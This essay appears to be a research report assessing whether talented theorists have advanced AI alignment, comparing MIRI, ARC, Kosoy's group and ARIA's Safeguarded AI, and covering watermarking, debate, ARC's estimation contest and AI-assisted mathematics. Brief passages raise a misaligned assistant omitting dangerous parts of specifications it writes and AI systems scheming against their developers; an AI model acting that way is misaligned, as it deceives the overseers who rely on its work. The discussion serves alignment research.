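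Monitoring is a better answer to the battery problem. The first time the full battery failed to charge, its behaviour would contradict the model, and the software could switch to the backup controller long before a blackout. This works when a model's errors show up early and do little harm, but less well if the first sign of an error is a disaster or if an intelligent opponent deliberately hides the signs.

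The proponents' strongest reply is that specifications leave people much less to check. A person can't read a neural network's weights or a million lines of code written overnight, but might be able to read ten pages of assumptions. In its second plan, ARIA accepts that trust then rests on those pages, and it funds tools that search for hidden assumptions and show the reader awkward cases. Checking the pages is better than trusting the AI, even if some errors get through.

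The turn to cybersecurity makes the objection easier to answer, since a program's code is already a mathematical object and needs less modelling than the weather. In Fisher's DARPA programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by experts, including on a manned helicopter. The proofs still depended on assumptions about the hardware, and they can't stop someone giving away a password. The work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this.

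A misaligned AI assistant could also leave the dangerous part out of the models and specifications it writes. ARIA says its approach doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but acknowledges that how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. It is therefore watching whether existing alignment methods keep working as models improve. In this respect, the programme relies on other people's progress in alignment and may not contribute much to it.

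### What two years can show about talent

Many of the grant holders already had other experts' respect before ARIA funded them, and their publications since then may add to it. But there seems to be no published outside review of the theory projects as a group, and no result yet that stands out the way logical induction does in MIRI's record.

The programme has fallen well short of its original goals. ARIA promised a proof of concept for an AI system that outperformed existing methods and came with safety guarantees, in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. It has cancelled the call that would have led to this system, and the broader agreement on gatekeepers hasn't happened. The cybersecurity projects have only just begun, so the revised goals are still untested.

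No AI developer is known to have trained or released a model differently because of the programme. It could still affect real software sooner than the other three programmes, because its new teams work on products people already use. Proven security would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into a system, and better containment could limit the damage an AI agent does.

This record is weak evidence against the talent claim. The theorists have had about two years and fairly small grants, whereas MIRI's programme ran for about a decade. Foundational mathematics often takes longer than two years to prove useful, as Codd's relational model did. ARIA also changed the programme because commercial AI improved faster than expected, which better category theorists couldn't have prevented.

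ARIA's spending suggests that it didn't regard theorists as the scarcest input. When it had £18m to reallocate, it expanded TA1 as a whole, where most of the money had already gone to software. It then committed £22m to applied security work. It closed the call for theory and hasn't announced another. But theorists cost less than software teams, so these sums don't show how much progress another £1m for theory would have produced.

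The grants kept specialists close to their existing work, so most studied how to describe systems and prove programs correct, and few studied how to give an AI the right aims. The project closest to that last problem is probably Kosoy's, which began years before the programme.

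## What happened when outside talent was brought to alignment problems directly?

ARIA mostly paid specialists for work close to what they already did. Paying some of the world's best mathematicians to leave their own subjects and work on alignment would test the talent claim more directly. Supporters of this idea usually mention Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA. No organisation is known to have tried it on the scale they want. But OpenAI hired a leading complexity theorist, other theorists have worked with an alignment researcher on AI debate, and ARC has twice invited the public to work on its problems.

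### Would it help to pay geniuses?

*Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) proposes a fellowship that would pay each person about $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Candidates would include Fields medallists, champion programmers and anyone else top alignment researchers would want on their ideal team. Colbourn was open to contracts as short as three months and payments as high as $1 billion. The fellowship might begin with a two-week retreat, and fellows would keep their pay whether or not they found anything.

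Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea of bringing in outside geniuses in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that famous geniuses have proved themselves in fields with quick feedback on whether a result is good, and might not do equally great work without it. They also chose fields where their talent was easy to recognise, which may not be where humanity most needed it. He thinks they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties of alignment lie, or be able to tell good work from bad. He says the funders couldn't tell either unless he evaluated everything for them, which he didn't have the stamina to do.

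He conceded that very talented people are more likely than a random person to make core contributions, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and have done the reading. He had slightly more hope in promising large rewards for good work already produced, separate from grants to people who might produce some. In the same list he wrote that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have worked on alignment instead and made real progress. So he thought trained talent could be useful, but that money and a record in another field weren't enough.

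His point about judging the work is hard to answer, because a funder who can't recognise progress doesn't know which fellows to keep. His claim about the recruits is difficult to test. He says a core alignment researcher must be able to write a list like his without prompting, and nearly everyone fails that standard before they start.

Yudkowsky said that MIRI would pay Tao if Tao wanted to work on the problem. But he said his advisers had always told him that money can't attract someone at that level to a problem that doesn't interest them, and that MIRI had found the same with university professors. In 2022, a LessWrong user called P. quoted this remark and asked whether anyone had contacted Tao. Nobody reported having made him an offer. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said on a podcast that he would want Tao on a team he planned to assemble when human-level AI was near, though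 he hadn't told Tao the full plan. P. drafted an email to Tao but held it back after hearing that someone with a much better chance would soon try. A later commenter asked for news, but nobody in the discussion reported an outcome.

One person who replied to P. doubted that top mathematicians ignore money. Abhinav Kumar, for instance, left MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies after helping solve a long-open problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions. The Chinese company Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists. But Colbourn notes that all four still work on subjects very close to their earlier research, which fits what Yudkowsky's advisers told him. Joseph Van Name, who also replied, argued that Tao would take an interest only if someone formulated an alignment problem that suited him. Van Name suggested problems in random matrix theory, on which Tao has written a book.

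Colbourn answered that Yudkowsky might be right, but that somebody should find out by trying. He was willing to contribute a significant fraction of his own wealth. He approached people and organisations with enough prestige to run the fellowship, but none of them took it up. By the time he published the proposal, he thought a worldwide halt to the development of human-level AI was more urgent. The potential hosts' lack of interest is only weak evidence of what mathematicians would have done with a firm offer.

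### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson's time at OpenAI is the closest thing to a trial of such a fellowship. Aaronson is a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies how much computation different problems require. Early in 2022 he wrote that only an absorbing technical problem would get him to work on alignment. But according to Colbourn, a serious offer seems to have been enough. Commenters on Aaronson's blog asked him what it would take, and Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, then offered him a job. Aaronson took leave in the summer of 2022 to spend a year on what complexity theory could contribute to AI safety, and stayed for two.

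His best-known result there is a watermark for text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability pᵢ and normally picks one at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random choice with numbers that look random but come from a secret key and the last few words of the text. It gives each candidate word such a number, rᵢ, between 0 and 1, and picks the word with the largest value of

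rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Each word still has probability pᵢ of being chosen, so the text reads normally. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether those for the words in a text are suspiciously high.

When the model is choosing between two equally likely words, the scheme picks the one with the higher random number. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, whereas the average in text written without the scheme would be 1/2. Over 300 such choices, the average for ordinary text would typically be within 0.017 of 0.5, so an average of 0.667 is ten standard errors too high. When the model is certain of the next word, the scheme can't affect the choice, so that word provides no evidence.

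OpenAI built a working version of the watermark but didn't release it. One difficulty is that a user can remove the watermark by having another model reword the text. Google has since put a watermark based on a related idea into text from its Gemini models. So this kind of mathematics has affected real AI systems, which no one can say of MIRI's theorems. But a watermark helps to catch cheating students and propagandists rather than making a model do what its users intend.

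Aaronson described watermarking as his main project at OpenAI. He recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, would encourage that work and then ask him to define mathematically what it means for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson had little progress to report on the definition.

### Theorems about debate

Complexity theorists have had more to say about debate, a method of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people can't check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which won. Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, proposed the method in 2018 with Christiano and Amodei.

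A long board game shows why this might work. A novice can't tell whether White can force a win from a given position, but can find out by watching two perfect players finish the game. In the same way, a judge with limited computing time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. However, perfect play may require far more computation than any AI system could manage.

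Irving took up this difficulty with two theoretical computer scientists, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. In 2023 they proved that an honest debater can sometimes win without perfect play. Suppose the debater can work out the answer in T steps, some of which rely on human judgement. It writes out all the steps, its opponent has to name one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Under their theorem, the honest debater needs roughly T steps of work, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is.

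The theorem assumes that people judge each small step correctly and that the honest debater can write out a complete argument. It doesn't show that training would produce debaters who play this way. A dishonest debater may also be able to hide a mistake by splitting up its argument. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains none. Its opponent may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime but be unable to say which claim is false, because that would mean finding a factor.

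In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate for such cases. The second debater gives each claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. They proved that an honest debater can win without vastly more computation than a dishonest one, provided that the honest argument is stable. An argument is stable if slightly changing the probabilities of its parts doesn't overturn its conclusion. The proof doesn't establish how many important arguments are stable.

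### ARC's prize for eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held its first open call on its original problem, eliciting latent knowledge. It received 197 proposed algorithms in January and February 2022, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000–20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

More than a quarter of the proposals earned some money, but none solved the problem. Later that year, ARC turned to heuristic arguments, an idea that came from its own researchers.

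The prize shows that people were willing to try. Their failure to solve the problem is poor evidence that they lacked ability, because ARC's own staff had also failed. The problem may have been too hard, or too loosely stated for anyone to recognise progress.

### A contest that a computer can score

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a problem on which a computer could measure progress. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it could now make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score, whereas its earlier prizes had been more pedagogical or less central to its agenda.

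Each entrant writes a program that receives the weights of a randomly generated network and estimates its average outputs over random inputs. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, compares these estimates with averages from a very large number of runs. A program's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses, and lower scores are better. In Phase 2, using less than a tenth of the budget does not lower the score further. If a program goes over the budget, AIcrowd replaces its estimate with zeros.

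AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase in total prize money from about $100,000 to over $150,000. The larger pool is still only about 3% of what Colbourn wanted to pay one person for a year.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the networks | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network, in arithmetic operations | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
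| Prizes for the best scores | None | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best idea | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The budget would allow about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network in each phase. One run of a Phase 2 network takes about 34 million operations (2 × 1,024² × 16).

ARC expected the best possible algorithms not to use sampling. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers therefore made the networks wider and shallower, to give methods like ARC's cumulant propagation a better chance.

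ARC conjectures that its method's squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L/n is the number of layers divided by the width. This ratio was 32/256 = 1/8 in Phase 1 and is 16/1,024 = 1/64 in Phase 2. For the third-order method (K = 3), the bound therefore falls by a factor of 8³ = 512, while the error from 65,000 random runs should stay about the same.

### What the entrants found

Much of what outsiders know about the methods comes from the entrants themselves, whose write-ups jamesrahenry (2026) summarised with help from a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. Some of the mathematics is more sophisticated than one might expect from a public contest. Kellen Heraty, for instance, used 66,048 input directions from a construction in coding theory, which are spread more evenly than random directions and have an expected error about a third lower. Heraty also claims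 to have proved that no other fixed set of that size, with non-negative weights, could do more than about 0.02% better on a standard measure of error. The proof applies to an idealised, infinitely wide network, and Heraty says it doesn't explain the entry's place on the leaderboard.

Another entrant, Team Puffi, worked on the kind of method ARC wanted. It borrowed algebra from cosmology to keep a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants. By its own measurements, this reduced the error after 32 layers by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method. The error also grew more slowly with depth, increasing by a factor of about 4.6 rather than 6.5 when the depth doubled. This is partial progress towards the algorithm ARC wants, whose error wouldn't grow with depth. Sampling with evenly spread inputs was still about eight times as accurate in Phase 1.

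These write-ups cover only part of the contest. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the first edition of the census, reports that one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented. It argues that this is because "score prizes reward silence", whereas prizes for ideas reward publication. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* says that prize winners must release their code under an open-source licence, so some of the missing methods should become public.

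The organisers also had to watch for cheating. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used varying amounts of computation on the public test networks but the same amount on all the private ones, which suggested that its author had fitted it to the public networks. At the end of Phase 1, two extraordinary scores disappeared from the top of the leaderboard, and jamesrahenry writes that no published technique could have explained them. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned any computation that its counting software couldn't measure.

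### One person and a language model

*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, is the most detailed account of a Phase 2 entry. 504aldo competed alone, without an institutional affiliation, and was tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September. AIcrowd's grader confirmed the score, but the explanation of the method is 504aldo's own.

The entry scored about 73 times better than a simple method from ARC's starter kit that tracks only means and covariances. This baseline is weak, because ARC has much better algorithms. But 504aldo calculates that ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget on these networks, so making it fit the budget was part of the challenge.

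One improvement rearranged the third-order calculation to give the same answer using 50% of the budget instead of 83%. Another approximated most of the useful fourth-order information by multiplying the covariances by a single number for each layer. This roughly halved the error with almost no extra computation, though 504aldo doesn't know why it works. Later changes cut the computation to about a quarter of the budget, partly through Strassen's method, a faster way to multiply large grids of numbers.

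Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all the code and the running log of results. 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. ARC had encouraged the use of language models, since it held the contest partly to find out how much they could do on such a problem.

504aldo published the code before the contest ended, along with 25 ideas that had failed. Another entrant then changed one number in the code and improved on the score by about 3.5%. A third tested the rule about fourth-order information in a different program and found that it held almost exactly in the first layer but hardly at all by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that they had measured different quantities, but admitted that the post had mixed up two versions of the rule, and corrected it. Demski thought MIRI's secrecy had deprived its researchers of this kind of feedback.

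On 10 September the leader was marius_binner, whose score was about twice as good as 504aldo's. 504aldo couldn't work out how the leading methods achieved their scores. These rankings are provisional, because AIcrowd awards the prizes by running each team's final program on unseen networks. Submissions closed on 17 October, and one entrant wrote that AIcrowd would announce the winners on 15 November. The leaders go by usernames such as marius_binner and suliman_tadros, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether they are credentialed theorists. 504aldo's write-up doesn't mention any academic training. If 504aldo has none, a credentialed theorist may not be necessary for this kind of problem, at least when a language model can do much of the work.

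The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reserve the idea prizes for the method that most improves ARC's understanding, so ARC may not value the highest scores most. It is less interested in finely tuned constants or indecipherable code from language models. It asks entrants to say which explanations came from a language model and whether they checked them.

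### Solving a problem and finding the right one

These trials fit part of Yudkowsky's argument. Outsiders did well when they could use a proof or a score to check whether they had succeeded. They did less well on eliciting latent knowledge, where ARC's staff had to judge every proposal. Aaronson got further with watermarking than with defining love for humanity. One could conclude that talented outsiders can solve a problem once someone has posed it but can't find the right problem themselves.

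ARC's two competitions differed in more than the precision of the question. Estimating averages for random networks is much easier than getting accurate reports of the information inside a trained model, and entrants in 2026 also had language models that could write and test a whole program. Either difference might matter more than precision, so comparing the competitions is not a fair test of whether a precise question helps.

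Some outsiders also chose their questions well. trim_qewas, whose Phase 1 score was unremarkable, took a working program and replaced its internal quantities with their true values, one at a time. If the result hardly improved, better estimates of that quantity could not help much. jamesrahenry reports that this ruled out 54 families of methods, including ideas nobody had yet tried. It is a good example of the research taste that AI safety employers say is hard to find, though the contest's scoring rule already defined what counted as an improvement.

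Brown-Cohen and Piliouras helped change the question about debate from whether perfect debaters would reach the truth to whether debaters with realistic computing power would. Aaronson's choice of watermarking was also sensible, because the problem was precise and useful and he could make progress on it. But the problem had little to do with keeping control of a highly capable AI.

Experienced alignment researchers can also pose a problem badly. ARC wanted to encourage alternatives to sampling, but the deep, narrow networks of Phase 1 favoured sampling. The organisers learned this from Phase 1, which lasted about six weeks, and changed the networks for the next phase. Someone working alone on a vague problem could take years to notice a similar mistake.

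The distinction therefore holds only in a narrower form. Outsiders found precise questions and made progress on them, but none of these trials produced a newcomer who identified a problem central to alignment that researchers in the field had missed. Few outsiders had the chance, since the contest's entrants had to accept ARC's question. Aaronson had a salary and considerable freedom to choose what to work on, but one person's two years can't show what a hundred others would have done.

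A fellowship like Colbourn's would give more people that freedom, but somebody would still have to judge their work. ARC has avoided this problem only for the prizes that depend on scores. Its own researchers judge the submissions for the $30,000 it offers for ideas.

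## Could something other than talent explain the differences in progress?

The outsiders who worked on alignment did best when they had a precise question. The same may be true of the programmes' own staff. If so, differences in how precise their problems were could explain progress that looks like a result of talent. The table lists the researchers' training alongside the three measures of progress.

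| Programme | Credentialed theorists, compared with MIRI in 2015 | Respect from outside experts | Advance on original goals | Effect on real AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (MIRI) | Three of six researchers | Mixed: lukewarm reviews in 2016, then high praise for logical induction | A good partial answer to one question; no design for an ideal agent | None known |
| ARC's theory team | A somewhat larger share | Some: a conference paper and outside work on one of its conjectures | Little on eliciting latent knowledge; met its 2025 goal for wide, shallow random networks | None known |
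| Learning-theoretic agenda | Fewer, at least at first | Good: two papers at a leading conference | Theorems about learning; no proof that an alignment protocol works | None known |
| Safeguarded AI | Many more | Many respected grant holders; no outside review of the theory projects | Far short; ARIA cancelled the planned demonstration | None known |

All four entries in the last column are the same, so there is no difference there for talent to explain. Sequent is a new theory nonprofit whose founders include Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics. They take a similar view of the whole field, writing that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale.

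In the other columns, progress doesn't increase with training. Kosoy's group started with the fewest credentialed theorists but has the clearest approval from experts. Safeguarded AI has the most credentialed theorists and is far from its original goals, though it is also the youngest programme. Only the comparison between ARC and MIRI fits the talent claim reasonably well, since ARC's researchers have slightly more training and a result closer to real neural networks.

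### Choice of problem

The best available evidence comes from changes within one programme, and the clearest example is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which changed its goal in 2025. ARC's researchers began with the problem about random points and planes. Their method takes the planes one at a time and keeps the best simple polynomial approximation to the answer so far. ARC reports that making this fast enough was tricky, and that its researchers solved this by building the approximation from Hermite polynomials, which suit bell curves. The later algorithm for neural networks also uses Hermite polynomials.

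Winer describes the result as a flywheel in his overview of ARC's research. Concrete problems led to technical progress, which clarified the overall plan and so led to more progress. Some new people joined ARC around the same time, but its senior theorists had been there for years without this happening.

The best evidence within any of the programmes that talent mattered comes from MIRI. In 2015 it kept its agenda but hired several trained mathematicians, and logical induction followed within about a year. This case also counts against the idea that a precise problem is enough, because the logical induction criterion was precise and MIRI's researchers met it, but no developer has used the result.

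The two changes are compatible. MIRI may have had questions that its earlier staff weren't trained to answer, while ARC had trained staff before it had a good question. If so, the bottleneck varied between programmes and over time. ARIA's change of course in 2025 can't settle the matter, because it didn't change what the theorists were working on.

Comparing researchers' work before and after they moved between programmes is a weaker check. Kosoy published her two conference papers after she turned from MIRI's problems to her own agenda. Her raw ability presumably hadn't changed much, but she also had several more years of experience and an expert group leader, so her choice of problem wasn't the only thing that had changed.

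### Feedback and supervision

ARIA's second plan supports the view that slow feedback holds theory back. In the November 2025 interview, ARIA's Dalrymple said that one of his two reasons for turning to software security was that feedback comes much faster in information technology. The organisers of ARC's contest likewise learned within weeks that their first choice of networks favoured sampling.

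Kosoy's record counts against this explanation. She can check a proof, and referees can judge a paper, but she can't yet tell whether a theorem brings a safe AI system closer. MIRI's theorists could likewise find mistakes in a proof as quickly as any other mathematicians, but had no way to find out whether the theorem mattered. ARC got fast feedback from its earlier experiments on rare outputs, but still didn't find a method that beat importance sampling.

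Supervision is a better-supported explanation. Open Philanthropy's advisers emphasised it in 2016, and Kosoy's second conference paper benefited from it. Sequent's founders think researchers learn through long experience and intensive mentorship which theorems are worth proving. But they don't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, and acknowledge that this may reduce those people's opportunities.

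"Logical Induction" is the main counterexample to the idea that supervision explains the difference, since it was written mostly by recent graduates with no senior academic in charge. Another is that Matolcsi could not pin down ARC's plan, even with the people who wrote it there to ask. Supervision may have failed in that case because the plan itself was unclear.

A shortage of supervision is also partly a shortage of talent, because only experienced researchers can supervise. Winer says that work on what to align a system to requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the alignment field, and that few people currently have both. Adding more people with mathematics doctorates would not quickly fix this, because someone at ARC would have to teach them.

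### Money and years of work

Differences in funding poorly explain the differences in progress in the table. Safeguarded AI has by far the largest budget, and MIRI's engineering-heavy project failed when MIRI had far more money than in 2015. Money did limit how much talent two programmes could use. MIRI hired Critch and Garrabrant after a successful fundraiser, and Kosoy's application for a third researcher's salary raised nothing. Sequent's founders say a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is now one of the bottlenecks to spending the available funds. If they are right, extra money would do less today than it would have done for MIRI in 2014.

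Some of the difference in progress comes from how long each programme has had. Kosoy set out her agenda in 2018, and her first paper at the Conference on Learning Theory came seven years later. ARC described cumulant propagation in 2022 and had a competitive version only in 2025. Anyone who had judged either programme after three years would have missed its best work. Safeguarded AI's theorists have had about two years so far.

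MIRI's record is evidence against the idea that time explains the differences in progress. Its theory programme lasted longest, but it produced its most admired result in its third year and published nothing comparable in the following eight. MIRI's secrecy makes this conclusion less certain.

### Starting after deep learning had won

MIRI began its theory programme in 2013, when it was much less clear that neural networks would lead to highly capable AI. ARC began in 2021 and could study networks from the start. On this explanation, ARC's work is closer to real systems because its founders chose their problems later, and MIRI's mathematicians were unlucky.

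Timing doesn't explain the difference very well. In a 2016 essay, Christiano's best guess about powerful AI was that a large neural network, combined with simple forms of memory and attention and trained by reinforcement learning, might reach human level. In *Returning to ARC* he calls this a good description of AI in 2026. MIRI's leaders knew his approach well enough to hold a workshop in 2017 on how it related to theirs. They could have made deep learning their target seven years before the programme closed, but they judged another approach more promising.

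Starting late didn't guarantee a good choice either. Kosoy set out her agenda when deep learning was already dominant and chose a more general theory of agents. ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 and had to abandon its machine learning plan within two years. The explanation is probably right about why MIRI's theorems have had no effect on AI companies, but it is better understood as a matter of judgement about which problems to work on than of unlucky timing.

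### How much should four cases change anyone's mind?

A small calculation shows how weak this kind of evidence is, even when it is favourable. Suppose someone starts out thinking the talent claim is as likely to be true as false. They then learn that a programme with better-credentialed researchers got better results. Suppose this result had a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The second figure is high because able people tend to join programmes that already look promising, and funders tend to follow them. The probability that the claim is true becomes

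(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57.

So a result that seems to confirm the claim barely changes its probability. If a programme with better-credentialed researchers did no better, that would be stronger evidence, this time against the claim. This result has a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so the claim's probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. These inputs are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

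The four programmes' results would not be independent of each other even if we knew whether the claim was true, because the programmes share people and funders, and the same rapid improvement in commercial AI affected every programme that was still running. We therefore can't treat them as four separate tests and multiply the evidence from each. If we could, and all four favoured the claim, its odds would rise from 1 to (0.8 / 0.6)⁴ ≈ 3.2, a probability of about 0.76.

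There are also only three comparisons, each between MIRI and another programme. If outsiders underrate MIRI because of its secrecy, all three are wrong in the same direction. Suppose that after one comparison favours the talent claim, a second would also favour it with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. A second favourable comparison would then raise the probability of the claim only from 0.571 to 0.585.

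### The strongest case for talent

The best defence of the talent claim is that choosing a good problem is itself a talent. The people who found ARC's problem were trained theorists, and Sequent's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, the main rival explanation, that ARC chose a better problem, is also an explanation based on talent. This defence is fairly persuasive, but it changes the advice to funders. They would need to look for people who are good at posing alignment problems, and a doctorate or an Olympiad medal is a poor guide to that.

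One person who defends a more demanding version of the talent claim online argues that none of these programmes has come close to testing it. This person reserves the word "genius" for perhaps half a dozen living people, each of whom has created or greatly advanced a whole field. Fields that progressed quickly, on this view, usually had someone like that as well as more than a hundred other top researchers. The same person considers Garrabrant brilliant but a level below this, and thinks a dozen researchers as good as Garrabrant at each of a dozen universities, or 144 people, would at least be similar in scale to the efforts behind past fields that made significant progress in a decade.

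Another commentator in the same discussion thought that even this might be too few. On this view, alignment requires a deep understanding of minds, which is much harder than anything people have done so far and might take many hundreds of geniuses. That figure is admittedly made up, but the four programmes are tiny by either standard. MIRI's twelve staff researchers of 2014–2017, ARC's five, Kosoy's group and the leaders of ARIA's 22 theory projects come to about 40 people, and neither commentator would call most of them geniuses.

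The trouble with this argument is that it is very hard to refute. If 40 good researchers fail, its defenders can say the problem needed 144, and if 144 fail, they can say it needed several hundred. The argument could still be true, since some problems do need many exceptional people. But to be useful to a funder, it has to predict something a smaller group could achieve. In the product model with an exponent of 0.7, ten times the talent gives about five times the output, so even a modest increase should have a visible effect. The results of 40 people would be no evidence of what 400 could do only if progress required a critical mass, and nobody has explained why alignment theory should work that way.

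The first of the two commentators conceded that more talent can just mean discovering sooner that a goal is impossible. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to put all of mathematics on a single logical foundation. If the whole world had joined them, it might only have reached Gödel's incompleteness theorems sooner.

The planned growth of two organisations may provide better tests. Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly and plans to hire more researchers. If ARC keeps its present goal, comparing its output before and after this growth would show what extra people add once a problem is well posed. Sequent aims to have 40–80 full-time staff within two years, working on several kinds of theory and experiment. Its founders think ideas from different fields will combine more often if the researchers see each other every day. Neither organisation will have hundreds of geniuses, but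 both should be large enough to show whether output rises with the number of researchers.

### AI systems as a supply of mathematical labour

AI has recently given every theory programme access to a large new supply of mathematical skill. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge. Entrants had a week to get AI models to answer ten research-level questions unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

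If theory programmes lacked people who could prove theorems, AI that can help with proofs should help them a great deal. Its effect on mathematics as a whole is still hard to measure. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, which began as part of ARC, looked for changes in the rate of discovery. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. By August, AI had also helped to settle all or part of three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomials. METR concluded that mathematics had probably sped up somewhat.

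METR found no clear speed-up in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, such as making a chess program stronger or training a small neural network faster. A computer can score most of these efforts, so quick feedback and cheap AI labour were evidently not enough to speed up progress. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping some improvements secret, or that people have spent more on AI in other areas, such as finding security flaws.

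Mathematicians use language models mostly for routine parts of their work. Pixton (2026), in *LLMs in math 2026*, writes that he now describes a messy example in ordinary language and lets a coding agent compute it. This takes a fraction of the time, and he can spend the time saved thinking about the mathematics.

Alignment theorists report something similar. Christiano says that ARC's researchers use extensive AI assistance, and he wants to hire an engineer whose job would include securing access to models and computing power. Kosoy and Pathak obtained a sharper bound from GPT-6 Astra, and in ARC's contest 504aldo left all the coding to Claude. ARIA's planned proof database would give each AI agent its own copy to work in and record dead ends.

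The models have helped less with agent foundations. In an online discussion, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher reports that a colleague tries to give a language model a task about once a day. The models are good at finding known facts, and occasionally combine several into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. They have also made coding dramatically faster. For anything novel, the researcher calls them "almost always useless", because they string together relevant-sounding words that make no sense. The researcher was mainly describing models that companies have since replaced, and was still testing two newer ones.

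Christiano expects conceptual work to keep lagging for a while, even when AI is speeding up almost everything else. He worries that AI systems will produce conceptual "slop", research optimised to look good in the short term. Scarce human attention would then limit any ambitious project that people hadn't already broken down into systematic steps. Even very competent AI systems would have trouble dividing such work among many copies of themselves over a short period. People also might not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them.

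Some parts of ARC's agenda produce results that are easier to check than others. If an AI system finds a better estimator for random networks, ARC can measure its error the same day. If it proposes a definition of "mechanistic", somebody has to think hard about whether the definition captures what ARC wants, and a plausible wrong answer could waste months. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They say an automated research programme should end by producing a reliable estimate of the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming against its developers, but several of the tasks that go into such an estimate are hard for people to check.

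The lag may not last. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that people can evaluate either a piece of research or the process that produced it, including the AI system that did the work. Problems with both kinds of evaluation will also delay commercially valuable uses of AI, so companies have strong reasons to solve them, and alignment theorists would benefit even if nobody solved them for the sake of alignment.

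So far, few people have tried to use AI labour for alignment theory on a large scale. *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, a May 2026 essay, says that almost nobody was building the infrastructure to turn more than $100 million of computing credits into safety-relevant mathematics. It describes building tools for conceptual work as a much harder problem. Sequent hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, and expects most of its impact to come from automation if it succeeds.

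The evidence so far counts against the idea that a shortage of theorem-provers was the main bottleneck. AI models have improved bounds, code and calculations, but they aren't known to have produced the next important question for any of the four programmes. However, the strongest models have been available for only a few months. AI labour could also make human talent more valuable, because in the scarcest-input model, once proofs are plentiful, output depends on the people who decide what to prove.

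Human mathematicians may become easier to recruit as well. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by someone who works among them, reports that senior researchers are leaving for AI companies and that many others fear their life's work no longer matters. A year earlier, colleagues met warnings about AI with incredulous stares. Now they also ask what they should do, and the author has no good answer. MIRI struggled to interest established professors in its problems, but alignment theorists may soon have more volunteers than problems ready for them.
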